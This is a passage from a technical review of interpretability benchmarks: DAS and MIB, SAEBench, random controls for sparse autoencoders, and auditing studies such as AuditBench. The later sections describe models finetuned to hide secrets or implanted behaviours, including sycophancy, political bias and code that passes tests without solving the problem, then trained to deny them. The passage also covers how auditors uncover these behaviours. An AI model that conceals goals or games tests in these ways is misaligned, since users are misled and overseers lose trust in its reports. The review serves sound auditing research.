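where the logit difference is the model's preference for the right name over the subject. Each signal is normally 1, and a swap that inverts it makes it −1. Inverting the token signal should therefore reduce the difference from 2.82 to 1.29.

The score is the mean squared error between the predicted and the actual difference. DAS gets 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the token, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for the best assignment of whole heads. DBM gets 2.22 for position, so learning new directions barely improves the score there. An error of 2.08 corresponds to about 1.4 logits, almost as much as the 1.5 by which the token signal should move the output. Part of this error is unavoidable because the formula predicts the same difference for every sentence.

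### Why SAE features don't beat single entries

Masks on SAE features usually do worse than masks on the hidden vector's own entries, for example 51% against 63% for the answer position on Gemma. On the project page, Mueller and colleagues mention one exception, the continent variable on Gemma, where the SAE is slightly ahead at its best layer (72% against 71%). They also note that SAE results vary a lot. On Llama, the SAE gets 99% for the answer letter at its best layer but only 65% for the answer position.

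One reason could be that an SAE doesn't fully reconstruct the hidden vector. To make the SAE invertible, MIB adds the missing part back after the swap, using its value from the original input. If this part contains some of the information about the answer's position, the swap can't change that information, whichever features the mask selects. Single entries and principal components don't have this problem.

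PCA does particularly badly on MCQA, where Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 examples are too few to estimate good components. The published SAEs don't need task data for their features, so a shortage can affect only the mask.

### DAS trains on what MIB measures

DAS has an advantage because MIB scores methods by IIA, which DAS is trained to increase. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which extends DAS, describes DAS as maximising IIA. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that DAS's lead is unsurprising and treat its score as a "skyline", an upper reference point for methods that construct features without supervision.

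DBM and DAS have the same training objective, so the objective alone can't explain the ranking. The methods differ in how much they can adjust. Gemma's hidden vectors have 2,304 entries, so DBM's mask involves 2,304 yes-or-no choices, while DAS with 16 directions adjusts almost 37,000 numbers. For the answer letter, DAS learns half as many directions as the vector has entries, so it fits more than 2.6 million numbers to about 300 training examples.

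With this freedom, DAS could find a direction that the model uses or construct one that merely produces the right output. In CausalGym, DAS no longer outperformed the linear probe when Arora and colleagues corrected for DAS's ability to produce arbitrary input-output pairings. MIB makes no such correction. It tests on separate examples, but these follow the same templates as the training data.

DAS can't construct every variable that a researcher proposes. Even after training on about 30,000 addition examples, it couldn't make Llama behave as if it had a clear carry. Its score may not be the upper limit, because Mueller and colleagues did not search its settings exhaustively. One of those settings is the number of directions, which *Interpretability at Scale* proposes learning with a mask instead of choosing by hand.

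The comparison is therefore useful for researchers who already have a variable in mind and want to locate it. It can't show whether DAS would help someone who doesn't know what to look for, since the method requires the algorithm's outputs from the start.

### Matches through a dormant pathway

Even when a swap has the right effect, the model may not normally use the features involved. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden vector is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, so the output normally equals the third entry, but changing the second would change the output.

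Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden vector is (1, 0, 1), and the counterfactual input is 5. Swapping the third entry gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first and second entries also gives the correct output. The two inputs differ along this direction because their first entries differ, and the swap spreads that difference over both entries. The result is (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, even though the third entry, which the network uses, is unchanged.

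Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 on the IOI task. They used DAS to search the hidden layer of an MLP for a direction that represents which name comes first. Earlier research had found this MLP to be unimportant for the task. The hidden layer has 3,072 entries, but the MLP's output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the rest of the model. DAS could combine directions from these dimensions with dormant directions.

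They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed:

| What they swapped | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| The MLP's whole hidden vector | −8% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 127.5% |

A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name after the swap. Removing the unread part eliminates most of the effect in the MLP, even though that part has no effect by itself, but leaves most of the effect in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

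Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, where rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the genuine one, but they argue that this doesn't apply to GPT-2, because such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with other components.

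The problem is probably limited in MIB because it mostly uses the residual stream. Its accuracy measure, IIA, also helps, since the illusory MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. But IIA depends only on outputs, so it can't distinguish a dormant pathway from a normal one when both produce the right word. Researchers would need extra tests for this, such as removing the part of a direction that has no effect on later layers.

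### Flexible featurisers can match any algorithm

All of MIB's own featurisers except the SAE only rotate the hidden vector or leave it unchanged. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, and a more flexible function might find variables that no set of directions captures. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it.

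The proof makes several further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are, and the network must have enough neurons in the right order to accommodate the algorithm's variables. Two other assumptions show why the result holds:

- Different inputs always produce different hidden vectors. A flexible enough featuriser can therefore work out the whole input from the vector and compute any variable from it, whether or not the model does.
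- At every layer, some hidden vector leads to each possible output. After a swap, the featuriser can therefore convert the result into a vector that makes the model give the algorithm's answer.

The featuriser then solves the task itself, and the match says nothing about the model.

The proof doesn't show that training would find such a featuriser, so Sutter and colleagues tested this on IOI with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With an invertible neural network as the featuriser, they reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

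The largest model started to learn IOI at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer featuriser got nearly perfect scores throughout training, even before that point. Linear featurisers came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores followed the model's own accuracy much more closely. This supports MIB's use of linear methods, but Sutter and colleagues found that linear featurisers sometimes also scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task themselves.

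The non-linear featurisers worked on unseen examples, but failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. This suggests they had learned something about particular names instead of a general representation of position. An ordinary held-out set can miss this problem, so tests with new names or entities are more informative.

Restricting featurisers to linear functions avoids the theorem, but would miss variables that a model represents non-linearly. This matters more if such variables are common. Researchers have found a clearly non-linear code in small recurrent networks that repeat sequences. For pretrained large language models, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a causal variable with a non-linear representation, although some features need several linear dimensions. This is weak evidence that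 such variables are rare, because most searches have used linear methods. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Linear functions are reasonable when researchers have independent reason to expect a linear representation. Otherwise, they have to weigh a featuriser's accuracy against its complexity.

### Non-linear methods in the shared task

The objection became relevant to the leaderboard in the 2025 shared task. The only team in this track, Hirlimann and colleagues, submitted two extensions of DAS. Arad and colleagues, who report the results, call them the non-linear and the orthogonal featuriser. The non-linear one adds a small network during training:

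x̂ = tanh(W₂ · GELU(W₁x))

Here x is the vector of features, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and GELU and tanh are non-linear functions applied to each entry. The orthogonal featuriser uses only the tanh step. The table compares their IIA with that of DAS, with the best layer in brackets. A dash means the team submitted no result.

| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
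| Country, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Answer position, Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Answer letter, Qwen-2.5 | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

The gains on RAVEL average between 8 and 12 percentage points. The gains on multiple choice are at most 4 points and were measured on only 50 test questions. Arad and colleagues cite the theorem by Sutter and colleagues and warn that such featurisers might locate variables that the model doesn't have, so the results need further validation.

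Some details suggest that the RAVEL gains aren't due only to a featuriser that can match anything. The orthogonal version is much less flexible but does just as well on RAVEL. It also doesn't improve on DAS for the carry, where a featuriser that solved the task itself should have done better. The extra network is active only during training. If the final featuriser is a linear projection, the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, and the gain may come from better training or a better choice of dimensions.

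But the most flexible version has no carry result, and the team did not enter either method for IOI, whose private test set contains new names. Running both featurisers on a Llama model with random weights, and on cities absent from the training data, would make it much clearer whether the 12-point gain for the country reflects something in the model.

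## Tests of sparse autoencoders alone and against random controls

AxBench and MIB compare SAEs with other methods. Researchers who develop SAEs also need to compare them with one another, for example to find out whether a new sparsity penalty helps. They have mostly done this by measuring how well an SAE reconstructs hidden vectors with few active features. To test whether this predicts how useful an SAE is, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They used eight evaluations:

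- Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the hidden vector.
- Automated interpretability measures how well a language model can predict from a feature's description which texts activate it.
- Sparse probing measures how well one or a few features classify texts by a known concept, such as the writer's profession.
- Feature absorption measures how often a feature stays silent because a more specific one takes over its role.
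- RAVEL measures whether swapping features changes one attribute of a city or Nobel laureate but not the others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether setting a few features to zero removes an unwanted signal from a classifier.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether setting the features for one class to zero harms only that class's classifier.
- Unlearning measures whether suppressing features removes knowledge of dangerous biology but leaves other knowledge intact.

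### Feature absorption

Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Both should fire on "snake". But the snake feature can fire alone if its direction also contains the first-letter information. Training encourages this because the reconstruction is just as good and the sparsity penalty is lower. The S feature then fails to fire on some words that start with S, and its label gives no sign of these exceptions.

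Karvonen and colleagues measure this with first letters:

1. Train a linear probe for each letter on the model's hidden vectors. Its direction p serves as the true direction for that letter.
2. Find the SAE feature that best predicts the letter, and add further features as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. These are the main features.
3. For each test token that the probe classifies correctly, compute how much every feature contributes along p. This is aᵢ(dᵢ · p), where aᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ its decoder direction.
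4. If the main features contribute less than the hidden vector's own value along p, compute

absorption = O / (O + M)

Here M is the contribution of the main features, and O is the total from all other features with positive contributions. Suppose the hidden vector for "snake" has a value of 10 along the S direction, and the S feature contributes 2 and the snake feature contributes 6. Absorption is then 6/(2 + 6), or 0.75. The final score is the average over tokens, where tokens whose main features contribute enough score 0. O includes even very small contributions, so some of the measured absorption may be incidental overlap between directions.

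### Removing a spurious correlation

SCR uses short biographies labelled by profession and gender. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier learns to use gender as well as profession.
2. Train a second classifier to predict gender, and use it to find the SAE features that matter most for gender. The main results use 20 features.
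3. Set these features to zero and convert the result back into a hidden vector, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct.
4. Test the first classifier on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses.

The score is

SCR = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

where the best accuracy comes from a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 62% to 78% and the best is 94%, SCR is 0.5. A high score requires the SAE to put most of the information about gender into a few features that contain little about profession.

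### Whether good reconstruction predicts the other scores

Reconstruction did not reliably predict performance on other evaluations. The clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, so that the first features must reconstruct the hidden vector without the others. With fewer than 100 active features, it ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction. But in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features, it did best on five of the eight evaluations: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP.

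Increasing the dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features also had mixed effects. Reconstruction and automated interpretability improved, but SCR fell in most designs and absorption got worse in all of them, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

The two kinds of score are somewhat related, since the original ReLU design was worst at reconstruction and also did worse than the others on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR didn't appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model this small may represent concepts like professions too weakly for these tests.

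Some of the practical scores are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran the evaluations five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For TPP with 50 features set to zero, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. For SCR with ten features, the average was 0.174 and the required difference was 0.031. A version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues was much more stable. With five features, its average was 0.800 and the required difference was 0.008.

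Chanin also measured scores during training. With 500 features set to zero, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on. With ten features set to zero, SCR also fell in two of four SAEs, by roughly 0.05 and 0.1 over the whole run. Longer training could actually spread concepts over more features, so the falling scores alone don't prove that the metrics are wrong. But Chanin recommends against using either metric, partly because SCR also failed a test with known features.

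The choice of metric matters even more for small design changes. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 metrics, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the remaining metrics, including SCR with ten features, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

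Even a reliable ranking of SAEs doesn't show that the best one is good. On RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues therefore include a supervised method related to DAS as an upper reference point. It scores 0.87, while the SAE that Chanin reran scores 0.71. A lower reference point is just as necessary, and random controls provide one.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

If a score is supposed to show that an SAE has found something a model learned, it should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on three random versions:

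- the model as it was before training
- a model with all weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input

As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector at every token position, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

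They had a language model describe 100 features per SAE. The language model then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were ones that activated the feature. On the largest model, the AUROCs for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with inconsistent input vectors was close to 0.5. On the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

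A random transformer can do well here because it still gives each word a fairly consistent hidden vector. A feature that fires only on "bridge" is easy to describe, even if the model has learned nothing about bridges. To check for such features, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation on token t. A feature that fires only on "bridge" has an entropy H of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random ones, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. High entropy isn't enough to show abstraction, though, because the control with inconsistent vectors also had high entropy.

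The result therefore doesn't mean that SAEs invent features. Text already has a sparse structure, since any given word is rare, and random weights can preserve it. If an input is x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and the matrix D contains their directions, multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same features are active, but along new directions. An SAE that finds them correctly describes what the random network passes on. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect explains the results on transformers. They conclude that automated interpretability scores are insufficient evidence of learned computation, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

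Other metrics do separate trained from random models. Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison on one layer of Pythia-1B. SAEs on the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. On TPP, the SAEs on the random model scored higher. The researchers attribute this to differences between the models, because classifiers on the random model start from a lower accuracy. The sparse probing result has the same problem. An ordinary probe on the full hidden vector reaches 94% on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so part of the advantage of the trained model's SAEs may come from better hidden vectors.

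### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this problem by keeping the trained language model and making parts of the SAE random. They use three controls:

- The frozen decoder has random output directions that never change, while the encoder learns when each feature should fire.
- The frozen encoder has random input directions, so the SAE learns only the thresholds for firing and the output directions.
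- The soft-frozen decoder can change its output directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The table shows results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active features per token. Explained variance is 0 if the SAE always predicts the average hidden vector and 1 if it reconstructs every vector perfectly. The values in the last row follow from how the scores are defined.

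| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Guessing, or no change | 0 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the controls "match" fully trained SAEs. They pick the best control separately for each metric, and no single control comes close on all of them. In their significance tests, the fully trained SAE was better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three runs per SAE, a non-significant difference is also weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

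On RAVEL, as in MIB, an intervention that changes nothing already scores about 0.5, so the raw scores make the controls look closer to the fully trained SAEs than they are. Relative to that baseline, the SAE with a frozen decoder improves only about a quarter as much as the fully trained one. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, the controls come close because even the fully trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53.

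The soft-frozen decoder matches the fully trained SAE on RAVEL and nearly matches it on automated interpretability, scoring 0.88 against the SAE's 0.90. But the decoder is far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, while two random directions in Gemma's hidden vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Requiring a cosine of at least 0.95 to the starting point still allows a cosine of about 0.3 with a learned direction, and lowers the RAVEL score only to 0.68. So a small learned part seems to be enough for most of the effect, which is different from showing that random directions work.

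Both decoder controls also have a trained encoder. Automated interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when features fire, so the frozen encoder is the stricter control for them. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, far fewer than one would expect from a fully trained SAE with an average of 0.90. The frozen encoder still reached 0.64 in sparse probing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 features will correlate with almost any concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

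### Synthetic data with known features

Researchers can directly check which features an SAE has found by testing it on artificial hidden vectors built from known directions. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors with 100 entries from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. A direction counted as found if its cosine with an SAE feature was above 0.8. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%, so the task was solvable. TopK keeps the k strongest features for each vector, while BatchTopK lets the number vary between vectors.

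When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where its partly random versions again did almost as well as the fully trained one.

These vectors are unusually crowded, and their features are independent of one another. *SynthSAEBench* provides a more realistic test, with 16,384 features, many of which can be active only if a broader "parent" feature is too. When Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on it with k set to 20, TopK had the highest explained variance (0.90) and Matryoshka the lowest (0.77). The average cosine similarity between each true feature and the nearest SAE feature was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were in between,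 in the same order on both measures. Designs with better reconstruction therefore recovered more features, but high explained variance didn't mean that an SAE had recovered most of them.

This relationship doesn't hold for every design. *SynthSAEBench* reports that Matching Pursuit SAEs, which use a more flexible encoder, reconstruct better by exploiting overlaps between directions, without learning the true features. Matryoshka SAEs did worst in this test but best on most of SAEBench's practical evaluations. One possible reason for their poor result here is that Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their first experiment, which may not suit the new data.

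### Controls as part of a benchmark

If a random control scores well on a metric, a good score doesn't show that a method found the model's own features. The right control depends on the claim. A random transformer tests whether the score depends on what the language model learned, and a partly random SAE tests whether it depends on what the SAE learned. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three controls alongside every new SAE design, with the same data and settings, and reporting the gap between the SAE and the controls on each metric over several runs. By this standard, single-feature sparse probing is weak evidence on Gemma's layer 12, because an SAE with a frozen decoder achieves 87% of the fully trained SAE's improvement over guessing.

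Researchers can also use synthetic data to test the metrics. Chanin built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP in which the concepts are known features or combinations of them, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both active". He then compared the scores of 35 SAEs with how well each had recovered the true features. He also included SAEs with random weights and a perfect SAE made from the true directions, which a valid metric should rank far above the random ones. When SCR set many features to zero, SAEs that had recovered the true features better tended to score lower. Automated interpretability and RAVEL can't be checked this way, because synthetic features have no meaning in language.

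## Tests on finding what is not known in advance

AxBench gives every method examples or a description of the concept, and MIB gives every method the algorithm whose variable it has to locate. Prompting and supervised methods such as DAS can use this information directly, which helps explain why they did so well. But someone checking a new model for unwanted behaviour often doesn't know what to look for. An SAE lists thousands of features without being given a concept, so it might be more useful for this task than its scores on known concepts suggest.

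### The case for judging SAEs on discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Position*, where they distinguish tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. In detection and steering, the researcher specifies the concept, while in discovery the researcher looks for the concept that answers a question. That concept can be familiar. A researcher knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

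Their main example comes from work on news headlines by Movva and colleagues, who train an SAE on vectors that represent whole texts. They then pick the features that best predict how much attention a headline gets and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis that headlines with a certain property get more attention. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, using topic models or counting word sequences, and human raters found them more helpful.

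Unreliable features do less harm when they are used to suggest hypotheses than when they are used as detectors. Suppose a feature for protests fires on only 40% of the headlines about protests. It would be a poor detector, but it could still point the researcher to protests as a topic to investigate. The researcher can then label every headline directly and test the connection without the SAE. This test guards against false leads, but if the feature misses so many headlines that it no longer predicts attention, the researcher never gets a hypothesis to test.

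Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may consider tasks with known concepts more important. A stronger objection is that a language model might discover just as much by reading the outputs.

### Reading the outputs instead

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested this on model comparison, which Peng and colleagues list as a successful use of SAEs. Both of their methods start from two models' answers to the same 1,000 real user requests. In the simpler method, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, similar descriptions are grouped, and a language model summarises each group. In the SAE method, a separate model reads the answers, and its SAE shows which features fire more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Both methods produce statements such as "model A uses more tables".

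An LLM judge checked these statements on 500 new requests. Frequency is the share of requests on which the judge finds the described difference, and accuracy is the share of those on which it points to the right model. The statement that a model finetuned on risky financial advice gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 requests). A combined score would not show the gap between the two measures.

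The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency in three comparisons, but the simpler method's statements were more general. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it identified that one used tables to organise information, while the SAE method identified more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the simpler method detected that the model with the risky financial advice gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

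This supports the objection for differences that are visible in text. But the SAE here analysed only what the models wrote, so the experiment doesn't show whether looking at the models' own hidden vectors would help. The third comparison suggests that it might. One model had been finetuned to assume that the user is a woman, and neither method found this. Few of the requests could have revealed the assumption, and the model never stated it in its answers.

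Kempf and colleagues can check the differences that a method reports, but they can't count the ones it misses. Counting the missed differences requires models for which someone knows the right answer and hides it from the investigator.

### Models with a secret

The model that assumes a female user comes from Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They finetuned three kinds of models to use some information but not reveal it when asked:

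- The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it.
- The second follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, for example to answer in three sentences.
- The third gives advice that fits one gender, although the user never mentions theirs.

The investigator was a small language model with 4 or 8 billion parameters. It read one exchange with the finetuned model and the output of one tool, then guessed the secret. It was told what kind of secret to look for. For gender, it chose between two options, so random guessing would be right half the time.

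Black-box tools use only the text that goes into and comes out of a model. The most successful was prefilling, in which the researcher writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets it continue. A related technique has the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. The internal tools included SAE features and the logit lens, which converts hidden vectors into likely output tokens. Cywiński and colleagues ranked SAE features by

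score = average activation · log(1/d)

where d is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which the feature fires. A feature with an average activation of 4 that fires on 1% of tokens scores 18.4. One with an average activation of 10 that fires on half of all tokens scores only 6.9, because it probably says little about this particular exchange.

On ordinary requests, the logit lens and SAE features improved the investigator's guesses in most settings. The same information taken from the original models generally didn't help, so what helped came from the finetuning. Tokens were more useful than descriptions of SAE features, which tended to be broader than the secret.

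When the researchers asked for the secret directly, prefilling and writing the user's message led to the right guess more than 90% of the time for gender and the encoded instruction. Internal tools also helped, but less, and no tool did well on the secret word. A model can refuse a question without using the word internally, so the logit lens or an SAE may have nothing to find at that moment.

The investigator here knew that the secret was the user's gender, which is a much easier starting point than having to discover that a model makes assumptions about its users at all. This may explain the success on gender, despite the failure in the experiment by Kempf and colleagues.

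### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives the investigator less information. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing programs that pass the tests without solving the problem.

Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations that demonstrate it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. All the models then had further training, in a weaker or a stronger form, not to admit the behaviour. The 14 behaviours, two kinds of training data and two strengths of further training give 56 models.

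The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It knows that the model has an implanted behaviour but not which kind. It can chat with the model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten predictions, and a run counts as a success if a language model judges that any of them describes the behaviour. Each tool had 16 runs per model, or 896 in total. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. Such tests are hard to repeat with people, because investigators who already know the answer can't be used again.

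These are the average success rates for which the paper gives exact overall values:

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated writing of user messages | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
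| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of text outside the usual chat format. In the automated versions, another language model writes 20 or 100 different inputs and returns all the results at once.

Allowing ten predictions makes the scores generous, since nine can be wrong without penalty. A developer who had to follow up every prediction would probably also care about the number of false leads. *Distill to Detect* (2026), a later paper that reuses the investigator, is stricter and counts a session as a success only if the final report names the specific hidden preference, such as one for owls.

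### Where internal tools helped

AuditBench has five internal tools: SAE features, the logit lens, two steering vectors, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe hidden vectors in words. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against admissions. They made little difference on models that learned from conversations and had equally weak training against admissions. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

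The four groups contain 14 models each, so these effects almost cancel out. Honesty steering accounts for much of the loss, and the other four tools together average about three points above chat alone. Activation oracles and the other steering vector did best, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little in any group.

SAEs did help with one model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with SAE features, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with automated prefilling and text completion. This model was also one of the 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools, including the filter for SAE features, so the result may overstate how well SAEs would do on a new model.

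The comparison also favors black-box tools for a reason unrelated to hidden vectors. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools always return results for the same 50 general prompts, so the investigator can't use them to examine a suspicious answer. The automated black-box tools accept a hint from the investigator and generate new inputs based on it. An investigator who suspects a bias about AI policy can therefore get 100 relevant prefilled answers, but no SAE features from a conversation about AI policy. This may explain part of the difference between 58% and the internal tools' results.

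### Why good evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. In one test, a language model received all of a tool's output in a single prompt and made ten predictions. In the other, a classifier given the hidden behaviour checked whether at least 10% of the outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three reasons for it.

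First, the investigator often doesn't use a good tool. When text completion wasn't automated, the investigator never called it in two thirds of the runs. Even on behaviours that the automated version reliably revealed, the investigator succeeded in only about 15% of runs. With prefilling, it often wrote an opening that the model would probably have produced anyway.

Second, a tool can distract investigators from better strategies. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those that only had chat. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that had little to do with the hidden behaviour. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

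Third, recognising evidence is easier when you know the answer. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who knows the behaviour can see the connection, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator also misread evidence from outputs. Petri's summaries described a model that becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator took this for sycophancy.

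A test of the tool alone can therefore overstate how useful it is, especially if the judge knows the answer. A test with an investigator measures usefulness more directly, but a low score doesn't show that the tool's output lacks the relevant information. For example, the three automated techniques sample from the model in the same ways as their non-automated versions, yet their success rates are 16 to 23 points higher than that of chat alone. If Sheshadri and colleagues had tested only the non-automated versions, they could easily have concluded that these techniques were useless.

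Benchmarks should report both scores, and preferably use more than one investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents become more capable, so a ranking based on Claude Haiku 4.5 may not hold for a stronger model. Results may also depend on what the investigator knows about the situation. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gives Petri different resources, such as a codebase, for audits of coding agents and reports that the results can depend on which resources it has.

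### How realistic implanted behaviours are

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for tools that use a model's internals, but warns against taking such results at face value. Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared 33 finetuned models with the originals. They ran both versions on unrelated web text, averaged the difference between their hidden vectors at each of the first five tokens, and converted these averages into words. For a model finetuned on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". Steering the finetuned models with the averaged differences made them write text similar to their finetuning data.

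An agent based on GPT-5 used this information to identify the general subject of the finetuning for 91% of the models, asking at most five questions. Without it, the agent succeeded for only 39%, even with 50 questions. For comparison, the method needs the original model, which an outside investigator may not have.

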